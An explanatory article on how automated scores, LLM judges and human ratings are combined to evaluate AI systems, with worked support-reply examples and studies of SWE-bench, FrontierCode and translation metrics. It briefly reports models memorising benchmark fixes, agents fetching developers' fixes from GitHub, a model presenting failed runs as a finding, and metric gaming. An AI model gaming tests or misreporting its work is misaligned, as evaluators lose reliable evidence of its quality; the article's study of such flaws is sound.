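# Combining automated metrics with human evaluation of AI systems

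## What automated scores and human ratings measure

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well its output serves some purpose, for example whether a chatbot's answers are correct, a translation keeps the sense of the original, or generated code runs. An automated score is a number that a program assigns to an output without a person reading it. A human rating is a grade, label or preference from a person who has read or used the output. Most serious evaluations need both, because a program can score a million outputs overnight and a person can notice faults that nobody thought to write a check for.

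Automated scores and human ratings both measure quality indirectly. Researchers use the word "construct" for the quality an evaluation is meant to measure, such as helpfulness or factual correctness, to distinguish it from the score. The term comes from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that survey questions in that field are noisy measures of abstract things like personality traits. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the construct.

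*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for language models. About 81% relied at least partly on exact match, in which a program checks whether an answer is identical to the expected one. A language model served as grader in 17%, and 13% used human ratings. Just over half of the articles (53%) offered evidence that their scores reflected what they were meant to measure. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the share using model graders is probably higher now.

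### One reply, four scores

Suppose a customer who has already written twice asks a retailer's support assistant where the refund for a returned jacket is. The account record shows that the retailer sent $42.50 on 5 March and that banks take up to 10 business days. A staff member has written a reference answer: "We sent your $42.50 refund on 5 March. It will reach your card within 10 business days." The assistant replies: "The money left us on 5 March. Allow up to two weeks for $42.50 to show on your card."

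Exact match gives this reply zero, although everything in it is true. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. One way around it is to ask for an answer that can take only one form, such as a multiple-choice letter or an order number. Another is to use a program to check for particular facts. A check for "$42.50" and "5 March" passes the reply, but it would also pass one that included both and promised the money by tomorrow. Such checks can also fail correct text. In *System X* (2026), a check on support replies flagged any dollar amount absent from the customer's record, including a correct "$3.50" that the record stored as 3.5.

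Word overlap gives a reply partial credit for the words it shares with the reference. Six of the reply's 19 words match (on, 5, March, $42.50, your, card), or 32%. Changing "10 business days" to "2 business days" in the reference answer creates a false promise, yet 16 of the answer's 17 words still match, or 94%. Overlap measures resemblance to one good answer, which is a poor guide to truth when a single word can change the meaning. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe a similar problem at Airbnb. They treated even a more sophisticated similarity metric, which compares meanings and not only words, as a supplementary figure because a support case has no single correct summary and similarity does not capture factual accuracy.

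An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, usually against a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. For the refund reply, the criteria might be that the amount and date are right, that the reply gives an arrival time, and that it acknowledges that the customer has had to ask before. A competent judge would find that the reply meets the first two but not the third. LLM judges can handle paraphrase, which the simpler scores cannot. But they work only from what the prompt contains, and they have biases, such as favouring longer answers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, describes a model that lacked the full history of a conversation and classified a customer's mild question about a payment function as negative in tone. Human annotators, who knew the business, recognised it as neutral.

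A human rater might object to something the rubric doesn't cover, such as a curt reply to a customer's third message. The customer could say whether the reply settled the matter, which is even closer to what the retailer wants to know. But a rater who never opens the account record cannot tell whether 5 March is the right date. Raters also differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes for translation.

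Because raters disagree, evaluators usually settle on a gold label, the single rating they treat as correct for an item, often by combining several ratings. A set of items scored by both people and the automated method is a calibration set, which evaluators can use to measure and correct the method's errors. Wu and colleagues had 522 cases that could serve as one. The gold labels came from one expert auditor and so reflected one person's judgment. Human annotators made three passes over each case and took the majority label, and a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the same summaries by the same yes/no rubric. On whether a summary covered the customer's issue, the judge agreed with the auditor in 97.4% of cases and the annotators did in 95.9%. These rates make both look better at finding the label being sought than they were, because the published precision and recall imply that it applied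 to only about 6% of cases. Of those cases, the judge found 59% and the annotators 63%.

### Ranking, estimating a level, deciding on release

The retailer might want a score to find out which of two versions of the assistant is better (a ranking) or what share of replies is correct (a level). It may also need to decide whether to release a new version to customers.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluated an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, an LLM judge gave the answers an average of 1.442 for correctness, and human raters gave them 1.240. The judge bias, which is the judge's average score minus the average human rating of the same outputs, was therefore 0.202. If the judge overrated every system by this amount, the bias would not change their ranking, but the estimate of each system's level would be about 0.2 points too high. With a release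 bar of 1.4, for example, this assistant would pass on the judge's score but fail on the human ratings.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found larger distortions of this kind when it tested 12 judge models on grading single responses from 1 to 10. Preferred responses often scored above 8, but two of the judges gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8. The order was preserved, but a score of 7.5 on its own meant very little. For this reason, the benchmark in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates customer complaints, checks both whether candidate judges rank dialogues in the same order as people do and how far their scores are from the human ones.

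Errors can also leave the average score correct but make the ranking wrong. A judge that overrates one system by five points and underrates its rival by five gets the average of the two right, but may rank them in the wrong order. For example, the organisers of WMT, the main annual machine translation competition, published an automatic ranking of the 2025 entries but labelled it preliminary. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and select among them with automatic quality estimates, since those systems optimise for something close to the score. The preliminary ranking could still help participants draft their papers, but the official ranking was to be based on human evaluation.

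Release decisions often depend on rare events. A score within a point of the true average can still fail to reveal that one reply in 500 gives a customer's address to a stranger.

### BLEU, MT-Bench and the argument from correlation

Automated scores for open-ended text gained acceptance because they correlated with human ratings. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with human reference translations and penalises translations that are too short. BLEU was accepted as a proxy for quality because systems with higher scores tended to get higher ratings from human readers, and a development team could compute it after every change without hiring raters.

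Two decades later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made a similar case for LLM judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Six models answered MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions, and both OpenAI's GPT-4 and a group of 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the first-turn figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. The models are long outdated, but the paper did much to establish the use of LLMs as judges.

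Agreement also depended heavily on the gap in quality between the systems being compared, rising from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. The overall figure therefore partly reflects which systems were paired.

### Right about systems, wrong about replies

There are two ways to ask whether an automated score tracks human ratings. Suppose *m* systems each answer *n* questions, and let *X* hold the human ratings and *Y* the automated scores. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, with *C* standing for any correlation coefficient:

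- item level: (1/*n*) Σᵢ *C*(*X*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ), which correlates the scores of the *m* answers to each question and then averages over questions;
- system level: *C*(*X̄*, *Ȳ*), which averages each system's scores over all questions first and correlates only the averages.

Averaging each system's scores before comparing them can hide a great deal of error. For example, a judge that labels replies good or bad might be right about 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. If a share *q* of a system's replies is truly good, the judge will on average call 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q* of them good. A system with 70% good replies scores 58%, and one with 60% scores 54%. The order is right, and with enough replies the system-level correlation approaches 1, because the judged share rises linearly with the true share. Yet 30% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, and 58% is a bad estimate of 70%.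 The gap between the systems also shrinks from ten points to four, so telling them apart takes about seven times as many replies as with perfect labels.

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores and one system is long-winded, more data will make a wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

Real scores show the same gap between system-level and answer-level agreement. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine and had native speakers grade the answers. On text questions, the correlations with human correctness across systems were 0.867 and 0.833 for the overlap metrics chrF and ROUGE-L, and 0.950 for an LLM judge. On single answers, they were 0.594, 0.477 and 0.790. The exact size of the drop is unreliable because the two sets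 of figures use different coefficients and cover only a handful of systems. The task was also easy for overlap metrics, since most answers were names. The judge wrongly passed about five of every hundred answers and wrongly failed about four. These errors happened to nearly cancel out, so its overall share of correct answers was within a point of the human figure, an excellent estimate even though about nine in every hundred individual judgments were wrong.

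*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found a starker split between agreement on rankings and agreement on single comparisons with current models. Five LLM judges compared answers in 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, reversing only two of the 36 pairs. On single battles, these two judges agreed only weakly with the voter, with a kappa of about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly due to the voters, since each battle has only one person's vote. GPT-6 Luna's ranking was much further from the voters', with 15 of the 36 pairs reversed.

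A high correlation across systems is also easier to get when the systems differ widely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that, for search engines, adding more varied systems to a comparison can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot distinguish the top systems. Developers are usually choosing between those top systems.

The kind of score that is best for comparing systems is also not always best for judging individual segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reported that LLM-based raters were best at identifying the better translation system, while older metrics that compare a translation with a reference, such as chrF, did best on individual segments. The organisers called the segment result surprising, and it may not hold. Every LLM-based evaluator clearly beat chrF in the 2026 results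 reported in *Hy-MT3* (2026), though those results use a different segment-level measure and average it with the system-level one.

### Cost, speed, consistency and validity

Exact match, programmatic checks and word overlap cost almost nothing and give the same score every time. They are valid measures only in a narrow range of cases, and they become less valid as the range of acceptable answers grows. An LLM judge costs more per item than these metrics but far less than a person. At Airbnb, an LLM judge worked about 15 times faster than the human annotators. Human grading for CUS-QA took 106 hours.

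An automated judge can be consistent without being valid. Han and Kim had their judges evaluate about 500 battles three times, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned the same verdict each time on every battle, even though its agreement with individual voters was only about 0.3. Repeating a measurement exposes random error but not errors that the judge makes in the same way each time.

Human raters are slow, expensive and less consistent than automated metrics. Their ratings are most likely to be valid when they measure a human reaction, such as whether customers find a reply helpful. They are less so for factual correctness, where Biderman and colleagues note that human assessments can be flawed and biased. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five workers per response. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical worker's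 agreement with the average of the others was 0.320, while an LLM judge's agreement with the human average was 0.583. The researchers tended to side with the judge when they reviewed the cases where it differed from the workers. They suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each task.

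## Deciding what can be scored automatically and what needs people

Few tasks belong entirely to programs or entirely to people. A support reply contains an amount and a date that a program can check, and it has a tone that a program can't, so evaluators usually have to divide a task into parts and choose a scorer for each. Five questions help them do so:

1. Can a program check correctness? If it can, evaluators should let it.
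2. Does the check cover the whole construct? An LLM judge or a person has to grade whatever it leaves out.
3. Is the judge at least as able as the system judged? If it isn't, people who know the subject have to grade the difficult items.
4. What does an undetected error cost? As the cost rises, people should read more of the outputs that the automated score has passed.
5. Will anyone optimise against the score? If developers train or tune a system to raise it, they need fresh human ratings to find out whether quality has risen too.

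### Can a program check correctness?

Arithmetic answers are the easiest to score automatically. A program can convert "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" to the same number before comparing them with the expected answer, so differences in notation hardly matter. Code is nearly as easy to score because a program can run it. Evaluators usually grade a patch, a proposed change to existing code, with unit tests that call parts of the software and check the results.

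A program can check only part of medical advice. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kg, a program can confirm that 15 mg per kilogram comes to 180 mg, but it can't check whether the rest of the answer is sensible. A simple program can check almost nothing about tone or research quality.

Even for code, people have to write the tests, and the tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and became a standard measure of coding ability, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the developers addressed it. It must write a patch that passes tests the old code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. The tests come from the developers' own fix, and the model never sees them.

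OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the description. One such problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, described a single bug, but its tests were taken from a patch that fixed three.

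The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further progress.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

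### Does the check cover the whole construct?

A sound test can still measure too little. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Checking final answers is enough if only the answers matter, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a model could teach fractions.

Tests leave out most of what a project's maintainers look for when they decide whether to accept a code change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has compared test results with human review twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged into the project as it stood.

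Four of those 15 patches had passed all the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. The sample is tiny and both projects have unusually strict standards, so the result is better evidence of what tests can miss than of how often they miss it.

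The second comparison was larger and used actual maintainers. METR (2026) had four of them review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified problems, without telling them which patches came from AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. To adjust for reviewers' strictness and inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

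Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which a human contributor would normally do. METR says that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are also old. In a small check for the opposite error, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch that fails a badly designed problem can also be wrong.

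Asking maintainers to review every patch from every new model would be impractical. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to record their judgement in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. Programs and language models then apply the criteria:

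- Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Where their names or error messages don't fit a valid solution, a language model adapts them, which would solve the "get_annotation" problem.
- Another check runs the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they ought to fail.
- A further check looks for changes to files that the patch had no reason to touch.
- An LLM judge grades readability and fit with the project's conventions.

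A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would treat as a reason to refuse it. In one task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the patch would pass a test of behaviour, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer had made bypassing the function a reason for refusal. This level of detail took more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150, but Cognition can now grade any number of models without asking the maintainers again.

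Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more of these blocking criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a description reports a bug that also exists in a parallel piece of code, the patch has to fix both. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at launch, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. SWE-2 dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth among the eight models listed. The tasks also became larger and more varied, so the stricter criteria explain only part of these drops. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

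Other professional work shows a similar gap between benchmarks and human standards. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and also grades models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score roughly the same on the index, but Fable averaged 82% in the hand grading and Astra averaged 65%.

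One possible reason is that an index averages over subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows this for the two models' predecessors. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The hand-graded test is limited too, because it reflects one organisation's tasks and taste. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This selection partly explains why no model passed any task.

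Even an expert cannot measure an AI system's effect on users just by reading its output. The usual method is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with the system and without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a variant that randomly assigned people to one of two models. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A program could score the outcome, which was the script's running time, but the experiment still needed human participants. It was a pilot on a single task, so the figure may not carry over to other work.

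### Is the judge at least as able as the system judged?

When no program can check the answer, the reliability of the score depends on the judge's competence. Grading is sometimes easier than doing the task. For example, a modest model given the customer's account record can verify a refund date in a much stronger model's reply. Without such help, a weak judge may reject good answers that are too advanced for it to assess and accept persuasive mistakes, and there is a statistical limit on how much human labelling it can replace.

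Judging research quality is the clearest case for caution about automated scoring. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better in a November rerun, reported by Sarah Wang (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and Astra scored below it. Human judgments also need caution, since the 77% estimate implies that a qualified person would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

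GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models on Epoch AI's index, so a model can evidently be good at solving problems with checkable answers and poor at judging which research is worth doing. The hand-graded test supports this conclusion. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a response length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A judge prone to the same mistake might well accept that report.

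Tone is less intellectually demanding to judge, but it depends on things people leave unsaid. The Alibaba model had this difficulty when it mistook a mild question for a complaint. The nearest systematic evidence comes from *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a study of interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models each interpreted what the speaker meant in 712 excerpts, writing one sentence per excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all 3,560 sentences, and trained people rated 60 of them.

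The judge's ranking of the models broadly matched people's, but its scores were often far from theirs. On single excerpts, it made consistent errors in rating faithfulness and correctness, especially where the interpretation was not literal. People had rated only 12 sentences per model, so there is little evidence for the agreement about models. The judge was also older than some of the systems it graded, and its criteria differed slightly from the human raters', which may explain part of the disagreement. Han and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to eliminate weak models and people to make the finer distinctions. For a support assistant, that would mean letting a judge discard plainly rude drafts and asking customers or staff about the rest.

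Medical tasks vary in how well an LLM judge can score them. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which an LLM judge reached human-level agreement on summaries of electronic health records. A judge can compare a summary with the record. Advice to a patient has no such source text, and its worst fault may be an omission. The answer about paracetamol could give the right dose but fail to ask whether the child had already taken a cold remedy containing the same drug. A judge would need enough medical knowledge to notice the missing question, or a rubric from a clinician who had thought of it.

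### What does an undetected error cost?

If a system gives 10,000 answers a day, 1% of them are bad, and an automated check catches 90% of the bad ones, ten bad answers still get through each day. A retailer can tolerate ten curt replies, but a health service can't tolerate ten dangerous doses, even though the check is equally accurate in both cases. Reading a random 200 of the passed answers each day would find a missed error only about every five days. Clinicians would do better to read every answer that involves a child, a dose or an emergency, plus a smaller random sample to catch dangers that nobody thought to list.

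An accuracy score hides the difference because it counts all failures equally. Princeton University researchers make this point in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the US standards agency's draft advice on automated benchmarks. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, they had a language model check the full transcripts for breaches of fixed rules such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across all the models, which the final scores alone did not reveal. This second check was also automated, but it covered the steps the agent took as well as the result.

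They also recommend running each task several times. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail on the same 30% of tasks, in which case a company can send those tasks to staff. If it fails on different tasks each time, staff may have to check everything. The researchers suggest that 90% accuracy might be acceptable for an assistant that a person supervises but inadequate for one that acts alone.

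The work people must do to find and correct a model's mistakes also limits what a high average on a rubric can justify. In Epoch AI's October round, the two best models met 65% of the criteria, yet a manager would have rejected or sent back all of their outputs. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that the criteria models meet may be the easier ones, so meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't necessarily mean that 65% of the work is done.

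### Will anyone optimise against the score?

A score may be a reasonable guide to quality until developers start trying to raise it. It can also be inflated because the model has seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified uses public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, while the best reported score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. The two figures may not be connected, but an evaluator looking only at the score could not have distinguished a gain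 from memorization from real progress.

Agents can also find the answers while they work. In METR's 2025 comparison, several found the human developers' fix on GitHub. METR read what the agents had done and excluded those runs.

Training can favour whatever a program can measure, even without cheating. Many developers now train models with rewards from automatic checks, and METR suggested in 2025 that this might make models improve faster on checkable qualities than on the rest. Its 2026 comparison weakly supports this, since test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates. But among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no such effect.

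Cognition tries to find weaknesses in its scoring criteria before developers can exploit them. Each task's writer acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution. The writer then submits a valid but unusual solution to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it. An AI agent looks for further loopholes. Lu and colleagues say that wrong solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder to memorise but does not stop developers from tuning their models to the kinds of criteria it uses.

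The risk takes a different form in each kind of task. If arithmetic problems leak, evaluators can easily change the numbers. An assistant tuned to please an automated judge of tone may learn to apologise in every sentence, and only human readers will report that this is irritating. Measures of user behaviour are no safer, because if a retailer rewards its assistant for cases that customers don't reopen, the assistant can score well by making cases difficult to reopen.

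### Where people are the weaker check

Human approval is a noisy standard. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had already merged, although they rated most of the rejected ones as nearly ready. Competent reviewers may disagree about style, but a regression test gives the same result every time on whether old features still work. People checking a thousand sums will also make mistakes that a calculator won't.

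People can miss faults even when they look for them. OpenAI had three experts review each problem before admitting it to SWE-bench Verified, but flawed tests got through. The later audit found them partly because the engineers used models' failures to decide where to look. For FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition changed the accepted fix in 80% of tasks before using it as the reference solution, often because human or automated review had found a subtle fault. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project's developers had written, and Cognition reported it to them after a person confirmed it.

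OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro combined automated and human checking in a way that suits many evaluations. An automatic filter first narrowed the 731 tasks to 286 suspicious ones. Five engineers then reviewed each of these, which took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed for the full set. In parallel, AI agents investigated the same 286 tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, while the agents and researcher found 200. The engineers were also more likely to notice tests that checked too little, naming this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. Filtering first saves a lot of human work, but people will see flaws the filter missed only if they also review a random sample of the tasks it didn't flag.

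The table applies the five questions to the six kinds of task.

| Task type | Adequate automated score | What people must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | Numerical comparison with the expected answer | Whether the expected answers are right, and the working if the method matters |
| Code patches | Unit and regression tests, plus an LLM judge that applies maintainers' criteria | Whether the tests match the task description, and whether maintainers would merge a sample of the patches that pass |
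| Medical advice | Programmatic checks of doses and facts, with an LLM judge applying clinicians' criteria as a first screen | Omissions, every high-risk answer and a random sample of the others, all read by clinicians |
| Tone | An LLM judge, for screening out poor replies and rough comparison of versions | How readers react, especially to indirect or non-literal language |
| Research quality | Checks that the code runs and the figures can be reproduced | Whether the question is worth asking and the evidence supports the conclusion |
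| Effects on users | Time taken or result achieved, recorded by a program in a randomised trial | Benefits and harms that the recorded outcome leaves out, with people also needed as participants |

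## Collecting human ratings

Once evaluators know which parts of a task need human ratings, they have to choose who the raters are, what they see, what they record and how many rate each item. Bad choices can make human ratings less accurate than an automated score, in which case using them to check or correct the score would make the evaluation worse.

### Users, crowd workers and experts

Users know whether a reply solved their problem but often can't tell whether it was true, so a retailer that surveys its customers might also ask trained support staff to check the facts. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheap and easy to recruit. Experts find errors that users and crowd workers miss, but they are scarce and expensive.

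Machine translation offers good evidence of what expertise adds. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 WMT competition. For English to German, they used ten translations of the same news texts, seven by machines and three by people. Crowd workers' average scores for the ten ranged from 4.85 to 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. Professional translators' averages on the same scale ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, with all three human translations above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked one of the human translations fifth, behind two machine translations. Linguists had paraphrased that version as much as they could, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

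For Chinese to English, the competition's official ranking, which also came from crowd workers, correlated negatively with the ranking professionals produced by marking errors. Almost all the automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the official human ratings did.

Experts also disagree with each other. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, although most cases had only two raters. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. Removing the votes of seven physicians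 with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Improving the test items might help a little more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. Evaluators can fill in missing information before rating starts, but these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Removing vague questions would also make the test less realistic, since patients often ask them.

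### What raters see

Raters should see the information they need to check an output, but nothing that hints at which system produced it. To check the refund reply, they need the account record and the customer's two earlier messages. Freitag and colleagues gave their translators whole documents because a sentence can look right alone but be wrong in context. The researchers also hid the systems' names and gave each rater the documents and systems in a different random order, which keeps fatigue from always lowering the same system's scores.

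Model names matter because people judge a system partly by what they expect of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models. Participants first read a page about the model, which sometimes described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

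Before starting, people who had read a page overselling their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read a page underselling it gave 4.79. Using the model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The quality of the work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. Whether the model had met people's expectations strongly predicted how their opinions of it changed during the session, but the quality of the work did not.

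The quality scores came from GPT-5 and had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, roughly the same as the human raters' correlation with each other. That much noise could hide a modest link between quality and opinion. The experiment also covered only a single session, but it is still a good reason to hide names where possible. When people know whose assistant they are using, as customers usually do, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring their expectations and adjusting for them. They also apply their conclusion to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. That seems less certain, because Arena voters compare anonymous systems, and expectations can affect a vote only if the voter recognises a model from its answers.

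Even when raters don't know which system wrote an answer, its style can affect their judgment. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) tested deliberately flawed answers and found that factual errors lowered ratings less than shortness or bad grammar did. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) reported that raters noticed fewer factual errors when the text sounded assertive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistaken belief to a correct one.

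Evaluators can reduce these effects by having raters verify the facts before giving an overall opinion. They can also adjust scores for length, but this needs care because a longer answer may really be better.

When a study compares systems, the same rater should score every system's answer to a given question, so that a lenient rater raises all the scores together. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this by drawing simulated studies from nearly 140,000 professional ratings of translations. They counted how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original. Rankings were more repeatable when one rater scored all the translations of a text. The researchers also recommend giving raters equal workloads, but were less supportive of standardising each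 rater's scores afterwards, because it helped most when work had been assigned poorly.

### Rating formats

The table shows how five rating formats might apply to the refund reply, which gave the right amount, date and arrival time but did not acknowledge that the customer had written twice before.

| Format | What a rater might record | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric scale | 4 out of 5 | Why the reply lost a point, and whether another rater's 4 means the same |
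| Pairwise comparison | Better than the other version's reply | Whether either reply is good enough to send |
| Best-worst choice | The best of four replies, with another marked as the worst | The order of the middle two, and whether any of the four is good enough |
| Error marking | One minor error, the missing acknowledgement | How satisfied the customer would be overall |
| Rubric | Three criteria met and one not met | Any fault that the rubric's writers did not foresee |

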